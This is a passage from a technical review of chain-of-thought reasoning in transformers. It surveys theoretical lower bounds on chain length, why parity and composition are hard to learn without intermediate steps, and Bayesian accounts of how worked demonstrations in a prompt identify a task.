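| Reachability in a network with V points and E one-way links | E log V | A search outwards from the starting point |

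The multiplication chain uses the Fourier transform, a standard tool for fast multiplication, and takes far fewer steps than the method taught in school, which takes about N². Addition needs no chain, because a hard-attention transformer can compute each digit of a sum in one pass.

The bound for reachability follows from the bound for parity. A string can be turned into a network with an "even" point and an "odd" point for each bit. A 0 links even to even and odd to odd, while a 1 links even to odd and odd to even, so the string's parity determines where a path ends. The bound of E log V is proportional to the input length because the input lists E links, each of which takes about 2 log V bits to write. The chain that matches this bound improves on the n² steps of Merrill and Sabharwal, who had suspected that fewer might be enough.

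Under hard attention, a task that a finite automaton can solve needs no chain if it is in AC0. Otherwise, any chain that solves it must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

Amiri and colleagues do not prove that any task needs a chain of much more than linear length. Such a proof would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. A chain of t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, so the proof would also show that Turing machines need more than linear time for that task. Theorists have found this extremely hard to prove, even for problems they believe require exponential time.

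### Rank and iterated composition

The bounds above leave out constant factors. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives the exact minimum number of steps for a transformer with one layer and one hard-attention head. This minimum equals the rank of the task, a measure that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced in learning theory.

The rank of a task is the lowest rank of any decision tree that solves it. A decision tree is a flowchart that reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value. The tree's rank is the rank of its starting point. Each endpoint has rank 0. A branching point has rank r + 1 if both its branches have rank r, and otherwise has the larger of the two ranks.

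AND has rank 1, because its decision tree stops at a 0 and continues only after a 1. Parity of n bits has rank n. Every path through its tree must include all n bits, so the two branches at each node have equal rank, and the rank rises by one at every level. A one-layer, one-head model therefore needs one step for AND and n steps for parity.

A guessing game shows the link between rank and attention. A hard-attention head in effect ranks possible facts about the input, such as "the first symbol is 3" or "the fifth symbol is 2", and returns the first true one. Each step of the chain therefore provides one correct guess, and the wrong guesses before it add no steps. The next list can depend on what earlier steps found. Barceló and colleagues show that rank is the smallest number of correct guesses that is always enough, and they use this to extend rank to inputs that are not made of bits.

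Their main example is iterated function composition. The input is a row of n numbers from 1 to n, and each entry gives the position to go to next. The task is to start at position 1 and follow the entries t times. Take t = 3 and the row

4 7 6 2 1 3 5.

The first entry is 4, the fourth entry is 2, and the second entry is 7, so the answer is 7. The chain 4, 2, 7 solves the task in three steps, and in general t steps are enough.

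Suppose an opponent fills in the row as the model guesses. Then t − 1 steps are too few. The opponent accepts a guess only if it leads to a number other than 1 that no accepted guess has led to before. After t − 1 steps, the opponent has fixed at most t − 1 entries, and no two lead to the same number. The opponent then sets all the other entries to one unused number y. The path from position 1 can follow at most t − 1 fixed entries before it reaches y, where it stays. If n is greater than 2t, the opponent can always choose a y that differs from the model's answer.

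For any number of heads, a one-layer model still needs exactly t steps for this task once n is large enough. The same holds for finding the k-th 1 in a string of bits, which takes k steps. For other tasks, H heads can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of H.

### Composition with softmax attention

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on composition for a single layer with softmax attention. In one example, the prompt gives the name of Frédéric Chopin's father and the birthday of the man with that name, and the model must combine these facts to give the father's birthday. The general task has n facts of each kind.

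In the proof, three people share the input. Grace knows everyone's father, Faye knows everyone's birthday, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send just the father's name. Faye doesn't know which name matters, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits if there are n possible birthdays.

A softmax layer cannot transmit that much. Each head sums Faye's part of the input into d numbers, plus one for the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, Xavier receives at most H(d + 1)p bits from her. If n log₂ n exceeds this limit, the layer must get some questions wrong. If n log₂ n is twice the limit, the error rate averaged over random facts is at least one in six, by the theorem.

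For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the capacity is 66,048 bits, so the limit applies when there are about 5,300 people or more. A chain of thought removes this particular obstacle because the model can write down the father's name and then look up his birthday.

Longer compositions need longer chains. Barceló and colleagues report a result by Peng and colleagues showing that one softmax layer needs a number of steps at least proportional to t to follow the entries t times, when t = √(n/(dHp)). This bound grows only with the square root of n, so for the layer just described, t reaches 10 only when the row has about 6.5 million entries.

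*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the approach to several layers. It studies a task in which L functions are applied in sequence, each to the result of the one before. A small one-layer model can solve this task with L written steps, but an L-layer model without written steps can solve it only if the product Hdp exceeds n^(1/2^(4L)). The theorem relies on no conjecture, but it has little practical relevance. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even with a million tokens the threshold is about 1.06, which every real model exceeds. The theorem also sets a minimum for the size of the model rather than for the number of written steps.

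### Filler tokens and width

A row of dots did little for the models that Wei and colleagues tested, but Amiri and colleagues cite later work in which such filler tokens did help, including *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024). Filler tokens can help because each one gives the model another position at which to calculate. The model can then work on more parts of a task in parallel, which may let it solve some tasks that are too large to solve directly.

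The extra positions add width but no depth. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so the model could process all of them at once. Nothing that the last layer computes at one dot reaches the first layer at the next. In a model with 32 layers, a result can therefore pass through only 32 layers, even with a thousand dots. If the model instead generates a thousand tokens that each depend on earlier results, a result can pass through the 32 layers up to a thousand times, for a total of 32,000 layers.

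On the A₅ word problem, a wider model can multiply more neighbouring pairs at once, but longer lists still need more rounds of multiplication, while the number of layers stays fixed.

He and colleagues turn this into a theorem about trained models. A model cannot exceed the task's accuracy ceiling if its chain is replaced with tokens that do not depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a restatement of the question. The theorem holds for any number of replacement tokens up to a polynomial in n, however the model was trained.

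Amiri and colleagues prove that, under hard attention, the number of filler tokens needed to compute the parity of N bits grows faster than any polynomial in N, whereas an ordinary chain needs only N tokens. In their experiments with softmax attention, filler dots helped much less than writing out the running parities, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

A transformer can gain depth without writing tokens by running the same layers repeatedly before it answers. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped transformers can do everything a deterministic chain can do in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds is logarithmic. Each round of a loop passes on the vectors at every position, rather than the single token that a chain passes on.

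### Token budgets and compressed chains

If the minimum chain length grows with the input, any fixed token budget is too small for long enough inputs. Amiri and colleagues measured this for parity, using softmax transformers and strings of up to 500 bits. They trained some models to write the running parity after every bit and others to write it only after every k-th bit. Training succeeded up to a k of about 3.

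At that rate, a 500-bit string needs about 170 entries, and a budget of 1,000 tokens covers about 3,000 bits. If a longer string causes the model to ignore even one bit, it will be right on exactly half of all strings, the same as guessing.

Developers can also shorten chains by training a model to reason in progressively fewer steps. The parity bound allows a chain that keeps only every third entry, because its length still grows in proportion to the input length. It rules out chains that grow more slowly than the input, such as a chain of √N tokens.

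Chains for other tasks could not be shortened as much. On the median task, models that wrote the full chain always succeeded, but training sometimes failed when the chain left out every second number. He et al. trained small transformers to solve the A₅ word problem with chains of various lengths, and only those that wrote one step for each permutation succeeded. In principle, a shorter chain could work, because a model could multiply two permutations in each step. Amiri et al. also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, on parity and multiplication, and found that the models' chains grew at least in proportion to the input.

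### How far the bounds reach real models

The proofs for hard attention have little bearing on inputs of ordinary size. In the parity proof, each token accounts for at most cHL bits, but c grows very quickly with the number of layers. Even with the smallest possible values for the other quantities, the formula gives c = 3 for one layer, 27 for two and about 3.6 billion for three. The theorem shows that the chain must eventually grow, but the figure of about three bits per entry comes from the experiments. The bounds also describe the worst case, so a short chain could still work on most inputs.

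A larger gap is that the proof covers hard attention but not softmax attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so the circuit limits do not show that a softmax transformer needs a chain for them. Amiri and colleagues reply that, in practice, transformers fail to learn these tasks on long inputs without a chain, even if the architecture can express them. This makes a long chain necessary for learning, which the proof does not address.

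For tasks outside TC0, a softmax transformer with logarithmic precision needs a chain that grows faster than log n, by the argument about checking all chains in parallel. At constant precision, the same bound also holds for parity, without relying on any conjecture. The circuit results leave open whether a chain with length between log n and n could be enough.

Work from 2026 narrows the gap. The theorems of He and colleagues apply to logarithmic-precision transformers after any kind of training, but they do not establish how fast the chain must grow on a serial task. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) gives explicit short chains for hard-attention transformers. One of these computes the Strahler number, a measure of how heavily a tree branches, in 2n − 1 steps for a tree with n points. On binary trees, the Strahler number follows the same rule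 as rank. Computing this number is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no single pass can do it for trees of every size, but Dutta and colleagues do not prove that 2n − 1 steps are necessary.

Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of the transformer can solve any of their four tasks with a chain that grows more slowly than the input and that training can find. If so, reasoning models could need much less compute for such tasks. If not, they suggest, long inputs will probably require outside tools or a different architecture.

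## Whether a model can learn the right steps in training

A transformer that could solve a task with the right weights may never learn those weights. Many of the positive results so far rely on weights that researchers chose by hand. A real model starts from random weights and changes them by gradient descent, which measures the model's error on training examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this many thousands of times. It works only if the error provides some information about which way to move the weights. For some tasks, the error provides almost none when the training examples contain only questions and answers, but much more when they also include written steps.

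### Why parity is hard to learn from answers alone

In the standard hard case, the input has d bits and the answer is the parity of a secret subset of k of them. The learner has to find out from examples which k bits count.

Suppose the answer is the parity of the first and second bits, but a model uses the first and third. It will be right exactly when the second and third bits are equal, which is half the time. Any other wrong choice of bits also gives the right answer half the time, so a model that has found 31 of 32 relevant bits is no more accurate than one that has found none.

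The gradient shows the same problem. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the correct answer y is the product of the relevant bits, and let f(x) be the model's output. If training minimises the average of (y − f(x))², the gradient is

2·E[f(x)∇f(x)] − 2·E[y∇f(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs and ∇f(x) lists how the output changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on the secret. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so ∇f(x) cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. Averaged over all N possible subsets, the squared size of the second term is at most proportional to 1/N. With 64 bits of which 32 count, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and tiny errors in the gradient can drown the signal.

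*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) builds on this argument, which goes back to Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. When half the bits count, a network trained only on answers stays close to 50% accuracy unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d. The original argument averages over all possible inputs, but *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version for a finite training set, with weaker guarantees when the set is small.

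The examples contain enough information to find the subset. A program can treat them as linear equations and solve for the subset by Gaussian elimination, using a number of examples proportional to d. The theorem excludes this method because it requires the model to process each example separately. The theorem also allows worst-case errors in the gradient. It doesn't cover training on a few examples at a time, which can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights.

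The argument also doesn't apply when all the bits count, as in the parity task of the earlier sections, because there is then only one possible subset and N is 1. The one-pass models that He and colleagues trained on final answers failed on that task too, but that failure needs a different explanation.

### How intermediate steps make parity learnable

Wies and colleagues break the task into parities of two values. If the answer depends on 8 of 64 bits, the model first writes the parities of four pairs, then combines these into two parities of four bits each, and finally combines those two into the answer. Each of these seven steps has only two inputs, and 64 bits form only 2,016 pairs, so the right pair has a detectable effect on the gradient.

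Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier steps during training, even when it would have written different ones. Wies and colleagues prove that with this training, a simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a vector forward, can learn the secret parity in a polynomial number of updates. The same holds for every task in P if the training data contain the output of each gate in a circuit for the task. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, P includes tasks that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from questions and answers alone.

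The proof does not cover transformers, but experiments with a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, showed the same gap. The transformer learned the 32-bit task easily with steps, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than two million updates.

Kim and Suzuki prove the result for a transformer with one layer. They fix the feed-forward part in advance so that it turns the average of two values into their product, and the model only has to learn where each step should attend. At first, the model attends equally to all earlier positions. The gradient for a step xₘ contains products of the form xₘ·xₐ·x_b, summed over the n training examples. If xₐ and x_b are the right inputs, every product is 1 and the sum is n. Otherwise, positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving a sum of roughly √n. Once n grows slightly faster than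 d², this difference is large enough to distinguish the right pair from the others, and a single large update moves the attention to it.

The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, and in the hardest setting the answer depended on 32 of those bits. One model applied its layer to its own output 31 times, as a chain would, but training compared only the final output with the correct answer. It learned nothing, so extra computation alone was not enough. A second model was trained to match the correct steps, but it had to build on its own earlier steps during training. Its steps improved, but its final answers remained no better than guessing. Models did solve the task when trained with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones carried useful information.

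Kim and Suzuki attribute the second model's failure to accumulated errors. This means that correct targets may not be enough during training if the model has to learn a late step from inputs that are still wrong.

### The globality barrier

The parity proof needs a large family of possible secrets, but many tasks have just one rule. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure of difficulty for a single task. Its globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, taken together, give a useful clue to the answer. The count of each token in the whole input comes free. For an input X of n tokens with answer Y, the degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

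I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ for some constant c.

X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the token counts, and I for mutual information, which is zero when X[S] and P together give no information about Y. A secret parity of k bits has globality k if k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 of the relevant bits give no information about the parity.

The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a network with 2n points, which form either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n. The model must decide whether two given points are connected. With n = 3, the network is either a hexagon or two triangles. Any two links look the same in both cases, and only a third can show that a triangle closes. In general, n − 1 links are never enough to tell the two cases apart, so the globality is at least n.

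Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10, 25 and 85 million weights on this task. The number of updates they needed rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed from n = 7 onwards, even after 100,000 updates with 512 new examples each.

An easier test would have hidden the problem. On random networks with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates. It had apparently learned a shortcut, such as checking how many links each of the two points has, instead of learning to follow a path.

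Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove that growing globality prevents such learning for one variant of the cycle task, in which the input contains either three rings or one large one. The proof assumes random starting weights and gradient descent over all possible inputs. Only experiments support the rest of the conjecture.

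This barrier is separate from the circuit limits, because secret parity has high globality even though it lies in TC0.

Abbe and colleagues then ask which kinds of scratchpad overcome the barrier. An agnostic scratchpad, in which the model may write anything before answering and training scores only the answer, does not. The proof for the three-ring variant also holds for an agnostic scratchpad of any polynomial length. Results can differ on other tasks, however. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, which introduced the two-path task described earlier, gives a positive result for training on final answers.

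An educated scratchpad supplies the correct steps as training targets. How hard the task is to learn then depends on the globality of each step, given the steps before it. For secret parity with running products, the globality is 2, because each new product needs only the previous one and one more bit. For the cycle task, the model can start at one of the given points, follow the links and write down each point it passes, which lowers the globality to 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily with these steps.

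But the educated scratchpad failed on longer chains. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on networks of 24 points in which the path took 6 steps. The model solved networks of this kind perfectly but failed on networks of the same size in which the path took 12 steps, because the method it had learned depended on the number of steps in the training examples.

The inductive scratchpad prevents this by hiding the old steps. The model computes each new state from only the question and the latest state, and the software renumbers the positions so that every step looks like the first. With this change, the model handled the longer paths. Models trained on parities of up to 30 bits also worked on 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random starting weights. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18, and another from 4 to 26, though the second required a less natural way of writing the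 numbers.

Even the inductive scratchpad requires someone who already knows how to break the task into repeatable steps. Abbe and colleagues leave finding such steps automatically to later work.

### How many examples the steps save

The barriers above concern gradient descent. Other theoretical work studies how many examples any learner needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider a class of possible rules for producing the next token. One unknown rule from this class generates all the data. Applying it T times to a question produces a chain whose last token is the answer. The learner sees either the questions and final answers or the complete chains. In both cases, only the final answer counts at test time.

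One measure of the class's size is its VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. The table shows how the number of examples grows, leaving out the factors for accuracy and confidence.

| Class of rules | Final answers only | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|
| N rules in total | log N | log N |
| VC dimension V | V·T | V·log T |

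The difference in the second row depends on whether the learner sees the intermediate steps. With m complete chains, it sees all mT texts to which the rule was applied. With final answers only, each question could have led to any of about 2ᵀ intermediate texts, a number whose logarithm is T. Joshi and colleagues construct classes for which this difference is unavoidable, because any learner with fewer than VT/2 final answers will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

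The reduction in examples also depends on using the same rule at every step, as a transformer does. If each step could follow a different rule, the number of examples would grow with T even with complete chains.

The first row is the case in which the bound shows no gain. For a class of N rules, the number of examples that suffices is

(2/ε)·(log N + log(1/δ)),

with or without the steps, where ε is the permitted error rate and δ the permitted chance of failure. For the secret parity of 32 out of 64 bits, with both set at 5%, this comes to about 1,800 examples. Kim and Suzuki's model without step targets had 100,000 and learned nothing. It was not short of data, but it had no efficient way to search through 10¹⁸ subsets.

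Joshi and colleagues find the same pattern for a class of rules that output 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. They do not know whether training on the steps reduces the number of examples needed to learn these rules. But it does make the computation easier, because linear programming can then find a suitable rule in polynomial time, which no method can do without the steps if a standard assumption about the hardness of learning threshold circuits holds. They call this difference in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of training on chains.

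Their bound for N rules is a worst case, and Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, show when the steps do better. A wrong rule may give the right answer to most questions and still write the wrong steps for many of them. The steps then expose it much sooner. For the true rule h* and another rule h, they define

I(h*, h) = −log Pr[both write the same steps and give the same answer].

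The chain-of-thought information I(ε) is the smallest value of this quantity among all rules that answer more than a fraction ε of questions wrongly. A bad rule can match m examples with probability at most exp(−m·I(ε)). It follows that

(log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples are enough. Learning from answers alone has ε in place of I(ε). Suppose every rule that is wrong on more than 1% of answers also writes different steps for at least half of the questions. I(ε) is then at least log 2, or 0.69, and the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. In simulations with finite automata and threshold rules, the savings closely matched the theory.

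Steps that are independent of the answer give no gain. For example, if every candidate rule begins by restating the question in the same words, the restatement cannot help tell the rules apart. At the other extreme, if a chain spelled out the whole rule, one example would be enough.

The results so far assume that one of the candidate rules fits the data perfectly. Altabaa and colleagues show that without this assumption, training on the steps can do harm. In their example, some rule gets every answer right, but no rule reproduces any of the written chains. A learner that tries to match the chains finds all the rules equally bad and may pick any of them, even though it would have found a good one by looking only at the answers. Training on worked solutions could therefore be worse than training on answers alone if the model cannot imitate the solutions.

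### Steps that connect separate pieces of training data

In the parity task, the examples contain everything relevant, but the pattern is difficult to find. Ordinary text often presents a different difficulty, because two related facts never appear together. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but few texts link France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has seen often.

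In symbols, let A be what the model knows, C what it wants to know, and B something in between, such that A tells us nothing more about C once B is known. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B)·P(B | A),

where the sum runs over all values of B. Prystawski and colleagues prove that this route is more accurate for a chain of variables when training shows only neighbouring pairs. Their idealised learner has a pull towards equal probabilities. For a pair it has never seen together, the pull is all there is. For neighbours, the data partly overcome it.

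Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, B equals A with probability 0.9, and C equals B with probability 0.9. The probability that C equals A is then 0.82. A model trained on data in which A and C never appear together will estimate 0.5 if it predicts C directly from A. If it has learned a probability of 0.8 for each link, reasoning through B gives 0.68, which is still too low but much closer.

The test with transformers used ten networks of 100 variables each, with a million training samples from each network. Each sample showed only some of the variables. In training, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together, and the transformers were then asked for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other. Intermediate steps improved the estimates only when the samples were local, meaning they showed variables that directly influence one another. The model did about as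 well when it chose its own intermediate variables as when it was given the ideal ones. Training on local samples and reasoning in steps also took much less data than training on all the variables at once.

The account predicts that reasoning steps won't help when the training data are not local. If every sample contains all the variables, the model can learn the relationship between A and C directly. If samples group variables that are only weakly related, the model never learns the links a chain of reasoning would need.

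However, the experiment used pairs of variables chosen to be strongly related. When variables are weakly related, a model can come close to the right probability by ignoring A and outputting the overall frequency of each value of C, so reasoning steps can improve the estimate only a little.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, describe a similar benefit for arithmetic, where the chain turns an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. A model that has only seen single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can work out 7 × 26 from 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42.

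### Why trained transformers miss multiplication

Multiplication of long numbers is in TC0, yet transformers trained in the usual way do badly at it. A digit in the middle of the product depends on many pairs of digits from the two numbers and on the carries. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure to gradient descent on next-token prediction, which does not lead the model to connect digits that lie far apart. The evidence comes from analyzing the internals of a model that succeeded after training with implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. That model had learned the long-range connections.

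*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, each operation in long multiplication involves only neighbouring entries, and a model with just 321 parameters is enough. Long-range dependencies appear when the numbers are written in a single line. On this view, a chain of thought is only a partial remedy, because it adds sequential steps but leaves the digits in a line.

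Both accounts are compatible with the idea that good weights exist but ordinary training does not find them. The grid is also a strong hint from the designer, much like an educated scratchpad, so the tiny model's results do not show that a language model could find the layout by itself.

### Changes in task, length and format

A model may also learn steps that work only on questions like those in its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests this with language models trained from scratch, so that the researchers control all of the training data. The test questions differ from the training data in task, length or format. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks down outside the training distribution.

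"Mirage" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. In the cycle task, the model that failed on 12-step paths had learned to follow links correctly, but only for the number of steps it was trained on. Hiding the old steps was enough to make the same procedure work on longer paths. Failure at a new length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned only to imitate the form of reasoning.

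### Do small models represent large ones?

Most of these experiments use small models that start from random weights. A large language model has already been trained on text that explains parity, multiplication and how to search a network, so it may not have to discover the steps. It may also learn the steps from examples in the prompt.

This objection is strong against the globality barrier, because the theorem assumes random starting weights and Abbe and colleagues leave pretrained models to future work. It is weaker against the parity result, which holds for any starting weights and for models of any size whose gradients stay within a polynomial bound. Pretraining cannot reveal a subset chosen at random afterwards. A large model might still avoid the parity limit by writing out Gaussian elimination over examples in its prompt, since it would then be comparing examples instead of learning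 from gradients.

The bounds on the number of examples apply to large models in principle but are too loose to be useful. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. At 5% error, the formula for N rules would require more than 400 billion complete examples.

It is hard to test how large models handle shifts in length and format, because hardly anyone knows what their training data contain and therefore which questions are new to them. Small models avoid this problem, but they have seen very little data. Larger models may still have some trouble with these shifts, since Qwen3-32B also failed on the longer A₅ lists that He and colleagues gave it. However, the study limited the length of the chain, so it is hard to tell how much of that failure came from training and how much from the limit.

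## Whether a model can infer the steps from examples in the prompt

A pretrained model does not need further training to find the right steps if it can infer them from demonstrations in the prompt. It has to identify the task that the demonstrations illustrate and then carry out that task on a new question. Under strong assumptions about the training text, a few worked examples are provably enough to identify the task. Experiments suggest that language models often rely on methods learned in pretraining and use the demonstrations mainly to select among them.

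### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the task as a hidden variable θ. One example task is "double the country's telephone code", which turns France into 33 and then 66. Each step in a demonstration depends on the task, the earlier steps and chance. The pretraining text consists of many documents, each with several examples of a single task. A task's share of these documents is its prior probability π(θ).

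Hu and colleagues prove that a model trained on unlimited text of this kind, and large enough to fit it perfectly, averages over tasks in the way Bayes' rule prescribes. With x for the question, y for the answer and D for the demonstrations, the probability that the model ends with y is

Σ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | x, D),

where the sum runs over all tasks. The factor p(θ | x, D), called the posterior, is the probability of each task given the prompt. The model never has to name the task or settle on one.

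The earlier demonstrations 10 → 1, 011 → 0 and 11100 → 1 fit both parity and the rule "copy the first bit". Suppose copying is nine times as common in the training text, so the odds of parity against copying start at 1 to 9, and each written entry has a one in ten chance of departing from the rule. An entry then changes the odds only if the two rules disagree about it, in which case it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule it matches by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

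Without steps, the three demonstrations show only answers on which the rules agree, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. For the new string 11000, parity gives 0 and copying gives 1, so the model writes the correct parity, 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The steps can tell the rules apart even when the answers cannot. Suppose the steps for parity are the running parities, and the steps for copying repeat the first bit at every position:

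| String | Steps for parity | Steps for copying | Entries that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 11100 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

If the demonstrations show the running parities, the two differing entries multiply the odds by 81, bringing them to 9 to 1. The probability of writing 0 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Three more demonstrations with the same strings and steps would raise the odds to 729 to 1 and the probability to 0.899. The probability can never exceed 0.9, because even a model that assigns the rule a probability of 1 reproduces the 10% error rate of its training text.

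The whole improvement comes from reading the steps in the demonstrations. An ideal Bayesian model that saw the same demonstrations would do equally well without writing its own chain, because the probability it assigns to an answer directly equals the total probability of that answer across all possible chains. This benefit is therefore separate from the extra computation that a chain provides.

### Prompting error and pretraining error

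Real models have limited training data and see a limited number of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues measure the resulting error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's answer probabilities match those of the true task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

C · H · b · M · exp(−λn) / (δ · √π(θ*)) + pretraining error.

The long term is the prompting error, which comes from uncertainty about the task. Here n is the number of demonstrations, H the number of steps including the answer, M the number of wrong tasks, θ* the true task and C a constant. The number b limits how far the trained model's log-probabilities can be from the ideal ones, so the prompting error also depends on pretraining quality.

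The separation λ measures how well one demonstration tells the true task from the wrong task most similar to it. It is at most

1 − Σ √(p(s | θ*) · p(s | θ))

for every wrong task θ, where s runs over all possible demonstrations. The prompting error falls exponentially because the demonstrations are independent, so their evidence multiplies. In the example with parity and copying, random five-bit strings give λ = 0.2 when the demonstrations show only answers and λ = 0.59 when they also show the steps. The factor exp(−λn) drops below 1% after 24 demonstrations without steps, or after 8 with them.

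A task counts as wrong here only if its answers differ from those of the intended task. Hu and colleagues point out that Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics solve the same problems by different steps, so a model that cannot tell which one a demonstration used will still answer correctly.

Adding demonstrations to the prompt does not reduce the pretraining error. Reducing it requires more training documents or a network that can fit them better. Tasks that are rare in the training text are at a disadvantage because they start with a low prior and have a looser bound on their pretraining error.

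Hu and colleagues tested the split on small transformers trained from scratch. Each task was a random function, either a two-layer neural network or a decision tree, and the transformer had to predict its output for a new input. The logarithm of the error fell linearly with the number of demonstrations, then levelled off at about 20 demonstrations for the neural networks and about 65 for the decision trees. This matches the theory's prediction that error falls exponentially to a floor set by pretraining. On the trees, including intermediate steps reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but with 100 demonstrations the error was about 0.12 with or without the steps.

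The choice of steps also mattered. For the neural networks, showing the hidden units' values lowered the error a lot, while showing the output layer's weights lowered it only slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that the hidden units are the hard part of the function to learn.

They also prove that, for a perfectly trained model, demonstrations with steps are at least as good as demonstrations without them when averaged over tasks, with each task weighted by its share of the training text. On a particular task, steps that give little information about the rule can still make the answers worse.

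Sampling several chains and taking the most common answer does not remove the need for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues show that the error of this method falls exponentially with the number of chains, but their proof requires the prompt to contain enough demonstrations to identify the task. If the model has inferred the wrong rule, more chains will mostly repeat the mistake.

### What the Bayesian account assumes

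The theorem applies only if the true task occurs in the pretraining text, so it doesn't cover a rule that is entirely new to the model. It also assumes that this text is already structured like a prompt, as a series of independent examples of one task. The bound on pretraining error also requires every step to have a nonzero probability, which excludes strictly deterministic rules.

Hu and colleagues also assume that training finds the best-fitting weights, but gradient descent failed to find them for secret parity. Inferring such a secret from the prompt would be no easier computationally. By the bound, about 130 demonstrations are enough for an ideal Bayesian to identify which 32 of 64 bits are secret, but the theorem does not show that a trained transformer can weigh so many candidate subsets.

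A partial result suggests that attention can carry out the averaging. When the task is a linear map between feature vectors, a transformer with one layer that copies earlier steps and one softmax layer approaches the Bayesian average, up to a scaling factor, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

Shuffling the demonstrations tests the Bayesian account, because the order of independent examples should not matter. Fabian Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 violates a condition that every Bayesian predictor must satisfy. Hu and colleagues take the core of the argument to be that a model is not Bayesian if shuffling the demonstrations substantially changes its predictions. They reply that the finding does not refute their theorems, since commercial models may not have been trained on the kind of data the theorems assume. This is correct, but it also means that the theorems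 may not describe commercial models.

### Steps before the answer and after it

A demonstration contains the same information whether the steps come before or after the answer, so the Bayesian account alone gives little reason to prefer one order. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) derive a reason from how much the model has to work out for each prediction.

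They assume that a grammar generates the training text by combining operations such as "capital of" and repeating them for different objects. The description length L(f) of a function f is the size of the grammar tree that expresses it. An ideal next-token predictor favours short descriptions. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, "apply the same operation again" is a simpler explanation than a string of coincidences.

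Their first theorem counts mistakes. Give the predictor prompts of increasing length, up to n examples, and ask it to complete each one. On average over the choice of examples, the total number of wrong answers is at most proportional to

R + L(f),

where R measures how much longer a description becomes when it repeats one operation n times. The limit exists because each mistake gives the predictor some information about f, and a simple function has little information to give. If R grows more slowly than n, the error rate must fall to zero.

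Theorem 2 applies this to a task with two steps, f followed by g, such as finding a country's telephone code and doubling it. When the model answers directly, the bound contains the description length of f and g combined. With a chain, the mistakes on the first step are at most proportional to R + L(f) and those on the second to R + L(g). Each of these bounds holds on average over all choices of the other function.

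If the steps come after the answer, the model has to predict the result of the whole combination first, so the bound contains the full description length, as it does for direct answering.

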